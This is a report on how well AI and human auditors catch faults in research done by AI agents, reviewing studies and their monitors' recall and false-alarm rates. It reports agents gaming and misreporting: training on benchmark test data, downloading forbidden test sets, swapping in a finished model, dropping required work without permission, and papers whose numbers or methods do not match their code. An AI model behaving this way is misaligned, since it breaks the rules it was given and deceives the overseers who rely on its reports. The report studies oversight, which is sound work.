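Bai and colleagues also tested two weaker versions of the monitor, one that read only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the reviewers fell to about 45% on average. Both versions marked far too many items as failed, perhaps because the pass-or-fail checklist had no "unverifiable" option and a monitor that couldn't run the code still had to judge whether it ran. The experiment is good evidence that tools make a monitor more reliable, but it doesn't show how many deviations a text-only monitor would miss, because a monitor that marks nearly every item as failed will miss very few.

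A human review took 2.2 hours on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to review an agent's project and about an hour to review a human's.

### DiscoveryAgent and the value of an orderly record

A monitor that can open any file still has to find the right one. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the organization of the record affects this. The paper's research agent, which has the same name, works on one hypothesis per round. After every query to one of its tools, it saves the agents' conversations, the results and the report so far, and stores the code in Git with a label for the round and query. A separate audit agent can search this record but not change it.

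The experiment compared three research agents that had built classifiers for variable stars. Kosmos, a commercial system, left 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and files. A general coding agent left one working directory with its logs, code and outputs mixed together. For each of the three:

1. The researchers extracted 50 claims from the agent's final report.
2. They had Claude models corrupt 25 of the claims, for example by inflating a result, removing a caveat or inventing a validation step. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.
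3. An auditor received all 50 claims and the agent's record, and labelled each claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

The auditor was one of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra or Luna, with the same tools and settings for every record.

Queen and colleagues report F1, a score that combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

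Sol scored 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's record. That amounts to about two mistakes in 50 claims, since an auditor with 24 hits, one miss and one false alarm would score 0.96. Terra and Luna scored slightly lower. All three models did worse on the records of Kosmos and the coding agent, and Terra's and Luna's scores fell more than Sol's. Weaker models therefore seem to benefit more from an orderly record.

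When Sol had no record to check, its score fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent's claims, 0.135 for Kosmos's and 0.315 for the coding agent's. Flagging all 50 claims would score 0.67, so Sol must have left most of the corrupted claims unflagged. That is sensible without evidence, and it confirms that it is hard to judge a report's accuracy from the report alone.

Sol's misses on the other records show what makes evidence hard to find:

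- Kosmos's report overstated how much of the data one color band covered, as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Three of six auditors caught this. The dataset summary did not contain the true figure and only pointed to another file.
- The coding agent's report had lost a warning that the agent had used the same validation data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission, because the evidence was spread over several experiments.
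- The coding agent's summaries mixed scores from different versions of the model. Seven of nine auditors still caught inflated scores for rare star types.

The result supports keeping orderly records, but the three agents did different research and made different claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Queen and colleagues had language models rate the difficulty of the corruptions, and DiscoveryAgent's record kept its advantage after they adjusted for difficulty. A stronger test would give auditors both an orderly and a jumbled record of the same research.

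The task is also easier than finding a real deviation. The researchers changed the claims after the research had ended, so the true value was still in the record. An agent that used a lookup table from the start might call it a trained network in every summary it wrote. DiscoveryAgent's record includes many summaries written by the agent, and if they repeated the same false description, an auditor that compared the final report with them would find no discrepancy. Half of the claims were corrupted, and the auditor's precision would drop if false claims were rarer.

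#### People with an audit agent

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors in a paper with 36 planted ones. Four had the paper and the code, and they found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the saved record and an audit agent that could search it, and they found an average of 3.5.

The first group wasn't allowed to use AI, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of the AI assistant and the record. Even with both, people found only about a tenth of the planted errors. They could sometimes correct the assistant, however. One participant disputed a numerical error it had flagged and pointed to a figure in the paper, and the assistant withdrew the claim.

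#### Test data and a forbidden download

The audit agent caught a real violation in another task, in which DiscoveryAgent had to predict how changes to a protein affect its function. The researchers had told DiscoveryAgent not to access the test data. The audit agent noticed that the model used stored predictions, traced them to a download of the test data, and identified the round in which the download happened. The researchers went back to the saved state at the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated the system's files and restarted from round 6. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

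Without saved states, they would probably have had to discard the whole run. Blocking known addresses doesn't stop an agent from finding a copy elsewhere, so the later audits still mattered. Kosmos also retrieved test labels and scores from the internet in this task, and Queen and colleagues excluded it from the comparison.

A later audit found a deviation in method that no setting would have recorded. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose as copies of one another. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes beginning with "CD" counted as one family. Many of those genes are unrelated, and the error compromised that round's conclusion. The code ran correctly and produced a plausible list of gene families, so only a reader who knew what a paralog is could have spotted the mistake.

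### PostTrainBench's judge

A monitor can also enforce a few fixed rules. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base language model, one graphics card and ten hours to train the model for a particular benchmark. The agent may choose any method, but it may not train on the benchmark's test data or submit a different model.

After each run, a second agent, GPT-5.1 Codex running in OpenAI's Codex program, judges the code. Its prompt describes the code as a student's work, and it writes two verdicts to separate files, one on test data and one on models. Under the rules, for example, the student may download and run another model but may not fine-tune it or store it in the folder for the final submission. If the judge finds a violation, the run gets the score of the untrained base model.

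The prompt's rule for doubtful cases is inconsistent. It forbids data if nobody can determine whether the data overlaps with the test set, but it also instructs the judge to report no contamination if the arguments against contamination are stronger. Two judges could follow this prompt and disagree about the same run. A third verdict, "unverifiable", would remove the conflict.

In the later, larger set of runs, the judge flagged contamination 23 times, across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the best-performing agent, had 12 of these flags in 84 runs. Many cases were blatant. One agent loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark under the comment "Repeat the data multiple times to overfit to GPQA". Others took more effort to recognize:

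- An agent copied test problems but added "_custom" to the names of the functions.
- An agent studied which test questions its model got wrong and generated training data aimed at those failures.
- An agent used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the benchmark.

Agents can also break the rule by accident. The files of BFCL, a benchmark for using software tools, include a part labelled "train" that holds the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this. Those runs would have passed a check against a contract with the field "split: train".

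The judge found one substituted model. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished version of the model and acknowledged this in a note in its script. Both versions have 1.7 billion parameters, so a parameter count would not have revealed the swap, but a hash of the submitted weights would have, even without the note.

Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may produce both false positives and false negatives, and they don't report its accuracy. The 23 flags are therefore a count of what one model noticed. This count would miss contamination that an agent disguised well, and it probably overrepresents agents whose comments disclosed it.

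The judge's printed prompt also contains questions about only two of the benchmark's rules, and neither question covers what two of the agents did. One used OpenAI's models to generate training data, hours after acknowledging that this was forbidden. The other changed its model's configuration file so that the evaluation script would apply a different template, and disclosed this in its final message.

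An auditor can avoid such gaps by asking the monitor one question for every rule in the contract, then asking it to look for any other departures from the plan. Bai and colleagues noticed that MechEvalAgent found even more issues when they removed its checklist, though they call this observation anecdotal. A checklist makes verdicts comparable between runs, and the open request lets the monitor report problems that the questions missed, such as a lookup table.

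## What have audits of agent-produced research found?

Audits of papers written by agents have found many that describe a different method from the one in their code. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), from Google Cloud AI Research, gives the clearest comparison between systems. It audited 75 papers, three from each of five research systems on each of five tasks. The tasks are optimization problems in computer systems, such as placing language models on graphics cards (Prism) or sending data between clouds cheaply (Cloudcast), and each comes with a program that scores the solution. All five systems ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

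### Method-code alignment in 75 papers

For the alignment check, a language model compared a paper's method section with the submitted code several times, and the majority verdict was used. The model could excuse missing detail. A paper was supposed to fail only if it described a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in the code.

| System | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|
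| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne (the team's own) | 14 of 15 |

AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its papers in separate phases, and the writing agent sees data about the experiments but not the logic of the solution. One of its papers, on scheduling database transactions, presents a system called STAR with a compact binary encoding for detecting conflicts and a fast model for estimating costs. The code has neither; it uses ordinary Python sets and runs the full simulator at every step. When Meng and colleagues reran the code, it scored 3,214, within about 3% of the reported 3,311, so an auditor who checked only the score would have found little wrong.

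A common problem was that papers claimed a learning process their code did not contain. A DeepScientist paper described a 27-generation evolutionary search guided by a language model, but its code was a fixed load-balancing routine. ScientistOne's one misaligned paper made a similar claim about a routing routine that never called a language model.

ScientistOne is designed to prevent this. Its writing agent ties each factual claim to a piece of evidence, such as a line in a log, and a separate verifier checks the draft against that evidence. The gap between 3 and 14 papers is too large to be chance, but the two-paper gap between ScientistOne and AI-Researcher could easily be.

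The judges may also have been stricter than their instructions. Meng and colleagues sorted the problems in 25 misaligned papers, excluding those from AI Scientist-v2, and found a different class of algorithm in only 15. The other ten had missing or incomplete components, or code that appeared designed to mislead an evaluator. Some of these might have passed if the judges had applied their instructions literally.

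The other three checks gave these results:

- **Scores:** re-running the code reproduced the reported score in 5 of 12 papers for the two weakest systems and in all 12 for ScientistOne.
- **Task rules:** the audit counted ten papers by AI Scientist-v2 and one by AI-Researcher whose code broke the rules of the task.
- **References:** up to 21% of a system's references did not exist (42 of 201, for DeepScientist), while ScientistOne and AI Scientist-v2 had no invented references.

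### Two failures traced to their causes

Meng and colleagues traced many of the wrong scores to the step that produced them. Two of these cases show what an auditor's records need to contain.

AI Scientist-v2 tries many versions of an experiment in four stages, the last of which is ablation, and selects one version as its solution. In one Prism run the selected version scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation. The model that wrote the paper was given summaries of all four stages and took the score from the wrong one. This happened in four of the system's seven score failures. Meng and colleagues describe it as choosing the most favorable score, but one of the four papers reported a score 4.7% lower than the code produced, so part of the problem may be confusion. An auditor who searched the logs for 25.39 would find it, and only a record that links each score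 to the code that produced it, like the PROV graphs described earlier, would show that it came from a different version.

The second failure involved an environment variable, a named value that a program can read from its surroundings when it starts. In another Prism run, the solution contained a loop that tried different hyperparameters and kept the best ones, but the loop ran only if a certain variable was unset. The solution scored 26.26 during the agent's search, when the variable was unset. During the audit the variable was set, so the same file skipped the loop, used default values and scored 22.34. The code's hash would have been identical in both runs. A contract that covers the code and the configuration file would miss this difference unless it also covers the environment.

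The agent may not be responsible for the second case. The variable is named after the benchmark, and Meng and colleagues had added a "guarded" scoring routine to the agent's starting code, so the switch probably came from their adaptation of the system. The 26.26 was a real result that the audit did not reproduce.

### Limits of the ScientistOne audit

Meng and colleagues audited their own system and four rival systems, which they had adapted to tasks those systems were not built for. Their system discards solutions flagged for breaking the task's rules and checks its claims before it finishes a paper, so it was designed to pass tests much like the audit's. They acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results from the rival systems.

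The adaptation affected some of the alignment scores. AutoResearchClaw tends to spread its code over several files, but the tasks expect a single file, and five of its 15 solutions depended on helper files that were missing from the audited copy. The appendix to *ScientistOne* identifies this as the main cause of the system's failures on both scores and alignment, but the main text attributes them to the separation of coding from writing. A judge who cannot see a helper file may well conclude that a component doesn't exist.

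The comparison is worse for AI Scientist-v2. Meng and colleagues audited the highest-scoring solution instead of the one the system chose as best, but did not regenerate the papers. Each paper therefore describes a different solution from the one in the audited file, and according to the appendix, the algorithms differed in all 15 runs. They advise readers to leave this system out of comparisons on alignment and task rules. The alignment check still passed five of the 15 papers. Some of the paired algorithms may have been similar enough to fit the same description, but the result suggests that the check can miss a mismatch.

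People verified every problem flagged by the other three checks. For alignment, they reviewed only a sample of the verdicts, and *ScientistOne* does not report the sample size or how often the reviewers disagreed with the model.

The check on task rules also missed at least one real violation. One task was to reorder a table's columns so that a language model could reuse earlier work on rows that begin alike. A DeepScientist solution reordered the columns separately in each block of rows and then put the original column names back, which left values under the wrong headings. The scoring program counted rows and characters but did not check whether values stayed in their columns, so the solution's score of 0.697 was reproducible. The check missed the violation because only two of five judges flagged the code and the rule required three.

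The same exploit appeared in a paper by AI-Researcher, where a majority of the judges flagged it, and in one by ScientistOne, where only one of the five judges did. The published table therefore counts one violation although three papers had the exploit, and ScientistOne's perfect record on this check depends on the majority-vote rule. Meng and colleagues disclose both misses in footnotes. They also say the true failure rate is probably higher than reported, because nobody systematically searched the papers that passed.

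### Human reviews of FARS papers

Human reviewers audited the papers produced by FARS, the automated system whose experiment contracts are discussed earlier in this report. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers, 55 of whom submitted 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. The reviewers could open each paper's code, logs and raw output, and their instructions required them to check the paper's claims against these files. Most were outsiders, but two of the FARS paper's six authors are also on the list of reviewers.

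Reviewers recorded a formal integrity violation in 47 of the 282 reviews (17%), and these covered 39 of the 140 papers (28%). Yet when Claude Opus 4.6 read the text of the reviews, it found that 124 of them (44%) described at least one integrity problem. Most of the gap comes from the broad definition of a problem, as the six most common kinds show:

| Problem described in the review | Reviews | Of these, reviews with a formal violation |
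|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design | 64 | 22 |
| Numbers that contradict each other | 37 | 19 |
| Faults of language or reasoning | 31 | 4 |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 | 13 |

Reviewers usually recorded a violation when they thought something had been made up, and tended to list a confounded comparison or a weak argument as an ordinary weakness. They were asked to draw this distinction, so 17% is the better figure for suspected misconduct. The 44% figure is closer to a count of reviews that mention any defect on a long list. It also depends on how one language model labeled the reviews, and Tang and colleagues report no human check of those labels.

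The table can't show why a reviewer recorded a violation. A review that mentions both a flawed design and a fabricated result counts in both rows, even if the reviewer recorded the violation only because of the fabrication.

Invented methods or baselines, the category closest to a failure of method-code alignment, appear in 8% of the reviews, far below the rates in most of the systems that Meng and colleagues audited. FARS may describe its methods better, since its writing stage checks numbers and claims against the experiment's files. But the volunteers, who had five to ten papers each, may also have read less of the code than a language model would. Tang and colleagues write that the audit reliably catches the gravest failures, but they have no evidence of what the reviewers missed. In one of their examples, only one of a paper's three reviews raised concerns about its files. Another 45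 papers had only one reviewer.

Violations appeared in 44% of the reviews with the lowest rating and 2% of those with the highest rating that any reviewer gave. This doesn't show that the higher-rated papers were free of violations, because a reviewer who finds a fabricated result will lower the rating.

### Follow-up papers for national laboratories

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Minnesota, reports the highest failure rate. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit. Of the 135 papers they produced, 114 failed the integrity check, and none met all the scientists' conditions.

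Each task had a specification that listed what had to stay fixed, what the agent could choose, what counted as success, and which files the agent had to submit. It also set integrity rules, for example that every number in the paper must trace to a log. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, then answered a list of questions about each paper, its code and its logs. It judged every submission four times, and an answer counted as a pass only if at least three of the four judgements agreed on it.

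A paper failed if it failed any of its roughly 18 integrity questions. This rule accounts for much of the 84% failure rate, since an agent with a 95% chance of passing each question independently would still have about 60% of its papers fail. When Lee and colleagues required papers to pass only 90% of the questions, the number of failing papers fell from 114 to 104, so most of the failures were not near misses.

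The failures fell into overlapping categories:

| Category | Papers, of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| Held-out data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

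GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents passed on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own work, and language models sometimes favor text like their own.

#### Work dropped without permission

Lee and colleagues also read the full records of 64 agent runs. In 21 of them, the agent had, without permission, replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal. This is the closest any of these audits comes to counting deviations from a plan, but it counts changes whether or not the agent disclosed them. The sample is poorly described. It supposedly covers all nine agents, but Lee and colleagues say they drew it from 105 submissions, the number seven agents would produce.

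An agent's own audit can miss experiments that it planned but never launched. In one of the agent runs, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels (functions in its method) at two settings, 6 and 7, but the script that launched the experiments included those families only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished. Because the program took its list of expected runs from the launch script, it reported 41 of 41 runs complete and missed the four that the script had left out. A list of expected runs written before the experiment would have exposed them.

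Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked required files or had inadequate ones, so even a careful auditor would have struggled with many of them. Depending on the task, the required files included training logs for each random seed and a plan file timestamped before the evaluation. Lee and colleagues don't say how many agents failed to leave a dated plan.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

A failed integrity check doesn't show whether an agent invented a result or copied the wrong one. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Beyond fabrication* using the same 135 benchmark submissions, so their work doesn't independently confirm the benchmark's findings.

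The judge recorded failures on 52% of the integrity questions about whether the paper matched the code, 38% of those about whether numbers could be traced, 27% of those about whether the agent had followed the method stated in advance, and only 1% of those about hard-coded values. Typical failures were small and specific. One paper claimed 400 epochs of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds where the agent had run nine. A field-by-field comparison of the report with the log would have caught both.

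Two people then checked the sources of 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors and traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. The other 53 had no proper support, but 47 of them did appear in the agent's files, attached to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way. They conclude that misattribution is a major failure in this benchmark and that numbers with no source at all are a minority.

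The count alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered reported numbers to make them wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. A plausible number invented by an agent would therefore usually appear somewhere in its output. The annotators found 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) in the files, which is about the share that chance alone could produce.

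Some individual cases are more convincing. One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of how close two quantum states are) of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the files gave that value for the baseline, which looks like a copying error. Another reported an overhead of 1.57, but the only match was a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, so the number could just as well have been invented.

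An automated audit therefore can't rely only on searching for a number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It certifies a number only if the words overlap enough and the real number scores better than ten altered versions of it. It certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were correct. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were also traceable, so the lack of a certificate is only weak evidence against a number.

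Tracing reported numbers to runs also misses selective reporting, because every number in a selective report could come from a real run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite *InnovationEval*, a 2026 study by Epoch AI in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all.

#### A second judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same questions. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest faults in OpenAI's agents and the most in the open-weight ones, so the ranking of developers doesn't seem to come from GPT-6 Astra favoring its own company's models. The share of papers that fail is much less certain, because it depends on the judge. Each judge was consistent when it repeated a grading,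 so the two apply different standards. No experts settled the disagreements, so it is unknown which judge is more accurate.

### Why the failure rates cannot be pooled

The table puts these audits beside the 30 runs of ABE-Ralph, the system that reproduces published papers from contracts.

| Audit | What was audited | Auditor | Records compared | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
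| Meng and colleagues, alignment check | Papers by five systems | Gemini 3.1 Pro, by majority vote | Method section and code | A different algorithm | 36 of 75 papers |
| Tang and colleagues | Papers by one system | 55 volunteers | Paper and its code, logs and output | A formal violation in any review | 39 of 140 papers |
| Lee and colleagues, integrity check | Papers by nine agents | GPT-6 Astra, four times | Paper, code, logs and task rules | One failed question | 114 of 135 papers |
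| Lee and colleagues, run histories | A sample of runs | The researchers | Agent's actions and the task specification | Required work dropped without permission | 21 of 64 runs |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Numbers from 18 of the same 135 submissions | Two of the researchers | Number and result files | No file supports the number as described | 53 of 211 numbers |
| Yu and colleagues | Runs by ABE-Ralph | Software and a language model | Contract, code and results | Any problem the checks found | 17 of 30 runs |

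The three rows that count whole papers add up to 189 failures in 350 papers, or 54%, but this isn't a meaningful failure rate because the audits used different criteria and tasks. In one audit, a paper failed if a single answer out of about 18 was wrong, while in another it failed only if a volunteer decided to record a violation. The tasks ranged from adjusting a scheduling routine to original work in plasma physics. The last three rows are even less suitable for adding to the total because they count runs and numbers, and the numbers come from papers already counted in the third row.

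The reported failure rate depends as much on which agents are tested as on how failure is defined. In *Into the Unknown*, the best agent failed the integrity check on 4 of its 15 papers, and six others failed on all 15. Testing only the best three agents, with the same tasks and the same judge, would have given a failure rate of 53%.

The audits that compared papers with code all found that mismatches between the two were among the most common serious faults, and that results typed directly into the code were rare. A search for hard-coded results is easy to automate but would therefore find few of the problems.

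### Which audits used a plan

Only some of the audits could detect that an agent had changed the experiment. Yu and colleagues compared runs with a contract. Lee and colleagues compared runs with the scientists' specification, both in the run histories and in some of the integrity questions. Meng and colleagues checked runs against task rules that were also written beforehand, but these rules prohibited certain things in the code and left the choice of experiment to the agent.

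The alignment check, the FARS reviews and the tracing of numbers mainly compared the final paper with the code and files behind it. An agent that used less data than planned and accurately reported the amount, as in run C, could pass all three. The FARS reviewers might have criticized the experiment's design as too small, but they wouldn't necessarily have known that the plan called for more data. FARS keeps its contracts with the rest of its files, so someone could still compare the contracts with the runs.

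None of these audits measured the rate of undisclosed deviations. The count of 21 runs with dropped work, out of 64, includes changes that the agent admitted, and the 27% failure rate for following the stated method is a share of questions, not of runs. Lee and colleagues have published the agents' papers and run histories, so someone could measure the rate for at least some of the 135 submissions without running a new experiment.

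## How many deviations do auditors miss, and how many alarms are false?

The number of papers an auditor flags can differ a lot from the number that deviate. Correcting the count requires the auditor's recall and false positive rate, which can only be measured on a set of cases where someone already knows which ones deviate.

### Mismatches between papers and code

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 635 known discrepancies between scientific papers and their code, against which an auditor can be scored. Of these, 92 are real, with 42 drawn from problems that users reported on GitHub and 50 from papers by researchers who tried to reproduce published work. The other 543 are synthetic. GPT-5 created them by making small changes to research code so that it no longer did what the paper described.

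Each of 22 language models received a paper and its code in a single prompt and had to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). The models could not run the code, and the newest came out in February 2026, so a current model with tools might do better.

Recall depended on the type of discrepancy. The figures below combine real and synthetic cases, which makes them higher than the figures for real cases alone:

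| Type | Meaning | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code omission | The code lacks a step that the paper describes | 70% | 70% | 63% |
| Difference | The code does something other than what the paper describes | 68% | 64% | 56% |
| Paper omission | The code contains an important step that the paper leaves out | 52% | 45% | 42% |

A model can use the paper as a checklist for the first two types, but for a paper omission it has to decide which of the many details missing from the paper matter. In one real example, a network's code normalizes the data between layers, but the paper never mentions it. An agent that adds something to its method without reporting it produces the same kind of mismatch, so this type, the hardest, is important for audits of agents.

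Long inputs also lowered recall. GPT-5 found 77.5% of discrepancies when all the relevant code appeared within the first 32,000 tokens of the code prompt, but 50.7% when some of it came after 131,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall fell from 64.4% to 37.3%. Both models could read nearly all of the prompts in full, so the drop comes mainly from difficulty reasoning over long text.

Most of the leading models did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely absent from their training data. They may have memorized some of the older papers. Given only the code, the top eight models still found an average of 20.8% of the real discrepancies, compared with 39.9% when they also had the paper. Readme files that summarize the paper probably account for some of the 20.8%. An agent's new experiment won't be in any model's training data, so recall on such work could be lower than the headline figure.

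SCICOQA doesn't test for configuration errors. Its definition of a discrepancy excludes bugs, as well as mismatched default settings if the code supports the paper's values. For example, if a paper reports a learning rate of 0.001 and the code defaults to 0.01, the mismatch doesn't count as a discrepancy as long as a command-line option can change the rate. But an auditor of an agent's run would need to know which value took effect.

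The models' precision was much better than their recall. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand the reported discrepancies that weren't in the answer key. They found that 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were real, as were 86% of GPT-5's and 67% of those from GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model. After excluding minor cases and adding the discrepancies already in the key, they had 129, more than six per paper, and high precision is easier to achieve when there are so many to find. The test included no set of discrepancy-free papers, so it doesn't give a false positive rate.

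These recall figures are for individual discrepancies. An auditor that finds 47% of deviations will flag a run with three of them about 85% of the time, if it catches each one independently. It may report only one of the three, so a researcher who fixes what the auditor found may still have a run that deviates from the plan.

### The paper alone and the full record

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured both false alarms and misses in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They had two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, carry out projects on an invented classification task. For each of four faults, they assembled 100 projects with the fault and 100 without. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the projects, either from each project's paper alone or from its paper, logs and code.

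| Fault | Missed, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Missed, full record | False alarms, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks chosen to flatter the method | 33% | 52% | 13% | 42% |
| Test data leaked into training | 53% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 58% | 44% | 24% | 29% |
| Only the best results reported | 68% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| All four | 53% | 44% | 22% | 30% |

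With the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy on data leakage from 45.5% to 80%. Even with the full record, it missed a third of the cases in which an agent had reported only its best results, perhaps because finding them requires comparing the paper with every run in the log. False alarm rates of 22% to 42% are also far too high to treat a flag as proof.

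The task was easier than SCICOQA's in that each prompt named the fault to look for and gave rules for detecting it, while Baumgärtner and Gurevych's models had to search for any discrepancy. But the auditor was a mid-2025 model built for speed and low cost.

Luo and colleagues also found deviations that they had not planted. In a separate experiment with 40 runs, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A valid method should then score no more than about 80% or 70%, because it can't predict which labels are wrong. AI Scientist-v2 scored 100% in three runs. In five of its 20 runs, it had cut down the supplied dataset or invented a new one, though it had not trained on the test data. Agent Laboratory also changed the dataset in one of these ways in two of its 20 runs. Neither of those two papers disclosed the change, and some of AI Scientist-v2's papers didn't either.

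The accuracy ceiling is a clever check, but it would have missed the run in which Agent Laboratory invented a dataset, because that run scored 66%, below the 70% ceiling. The classifier's recall on this deviation is also unknown, because none of the four faults in its test involves replacing the dataset.

### Auditors of agents' logs

The highest published recall figures are for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but missed some subtle cases. The auditors caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and all of those cases were synthetic.

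The study is probably Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). Both accounts discuss how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's team had about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 using language models to analyze the evidence. Few people could read that much text, so the accuracy of AI auditors matters. The 98% figure comes from a news aggregator's summary, so it deserves some caution.

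According to OpenTools, the auditors raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of flags were correct. If 2% of the runs contained reward hacking, a 3% false positive rate would be enough to produce that ratio.

METR (2025) published 10,919 agent transcripts, covering 21 models and 403 tasks, to test monitors of this kind. At a 5% false positive rate, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of reward hacking and sandbagging. They could read the agents' reasoning where it was available, which helped a great deal with sandbagging. An auditor with only code, logs and a report would probably have lower recall.

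Auditors did far worse on deliberate sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), they had 90 minutes to judge each transcript of an AI safety experiment and estimate the probability of sabotage. When an estimate of 54% or higher counted as a flag, they caught 51% of the sabotaged experiments and wrongly flagged 31% of the others. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised these rates to 82% and 73%. Given one sabotaged and one honest transcript, they would have rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious only 59% of the time.

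### Why planted and blatant cases are easier

GPT-5 found 70.0% of SCICOQA's synthetic discrepancies but only 41.3% of the real ones. Paper omissions, the hardest type to find, make up about a third of the real discrepancies and an eighth of the synthetic ones, but this difference in mix explains little of the gap. If GPT-5 had found each type at its overall rate in both sets, its recall would have differed by about 3 points instead of 29.

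Part of the gap probably exists because GPT-5 created the synthetic cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not create them, scored only 10 points higher on the synthetic cases than on the real ones. A laboratory that plants deviations to test its auditor should therefore create them with a model from a different developer than the auditor's.

As with the corrupted claims in Queen and colleagues' test, a planted change can leave evidence of the original elsewhere in the record. The synthetic edits usually changed only a few lines in one file, so a comment or readme could still describe the original method. This explanation fits the results of the tests without the paper, in which the top eight models found 36% of the synthetic discrepancies but 21% of the real ones from the code alone.

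Naturally occurring cases in an answer key are often blatant because someone had to notice them. METR found its natural examples through human labelling, keyword searches and investigations of anomalous scores. Baumgärtner and Gurevych filtered their candidates manually to 124 discrepancies, then kept the 92 that passed a further check, mostly by two language models. Cases too subtle for these methods never enter the key, so missing them doesn't lower an auditor's measured recall.

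Such a case may even end up among the examples labeled clean, so an auditor that catches it appears to raise a false alarm. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a panel of three AI reviewers flagged two of 40 runs that the researchers had selected as clean controls. Both were real reward hacks that an automatic check had missed.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 runs

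Suppose an auditor has the 83% recall and 22% false positive rate that Luo and colleagues measured for data leakage with the full record. If it checks 1,000 runs, of which 200 deviate, it catches 166 of the deviating runs and misses 34. It also flags 176 of the 800 faithful runs, so slightly more than half of its 342 flags are false. About 5% of the 658 runs it clears still deviate.

If *d* is the share of all runs that deviate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of cleared runs that deviate is:

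*d*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*d*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

When deviations are rarer, precision falls, as in the earlier example, but fewer of the cleared runs deviate:

| Runs that deviate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are real | Cleared runs that deviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 3 | 216 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 166 | 34 | 176 | 49% | 5% |
| 50% | 415 | 85 | 110 | 79% | 18% |

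In every row, clearing a run cuts the odds that it deviated by a factor of about 4.6, which is (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *r*). The 0.4% in the top row is low mainly because only 2% of all runs in that row deviated.

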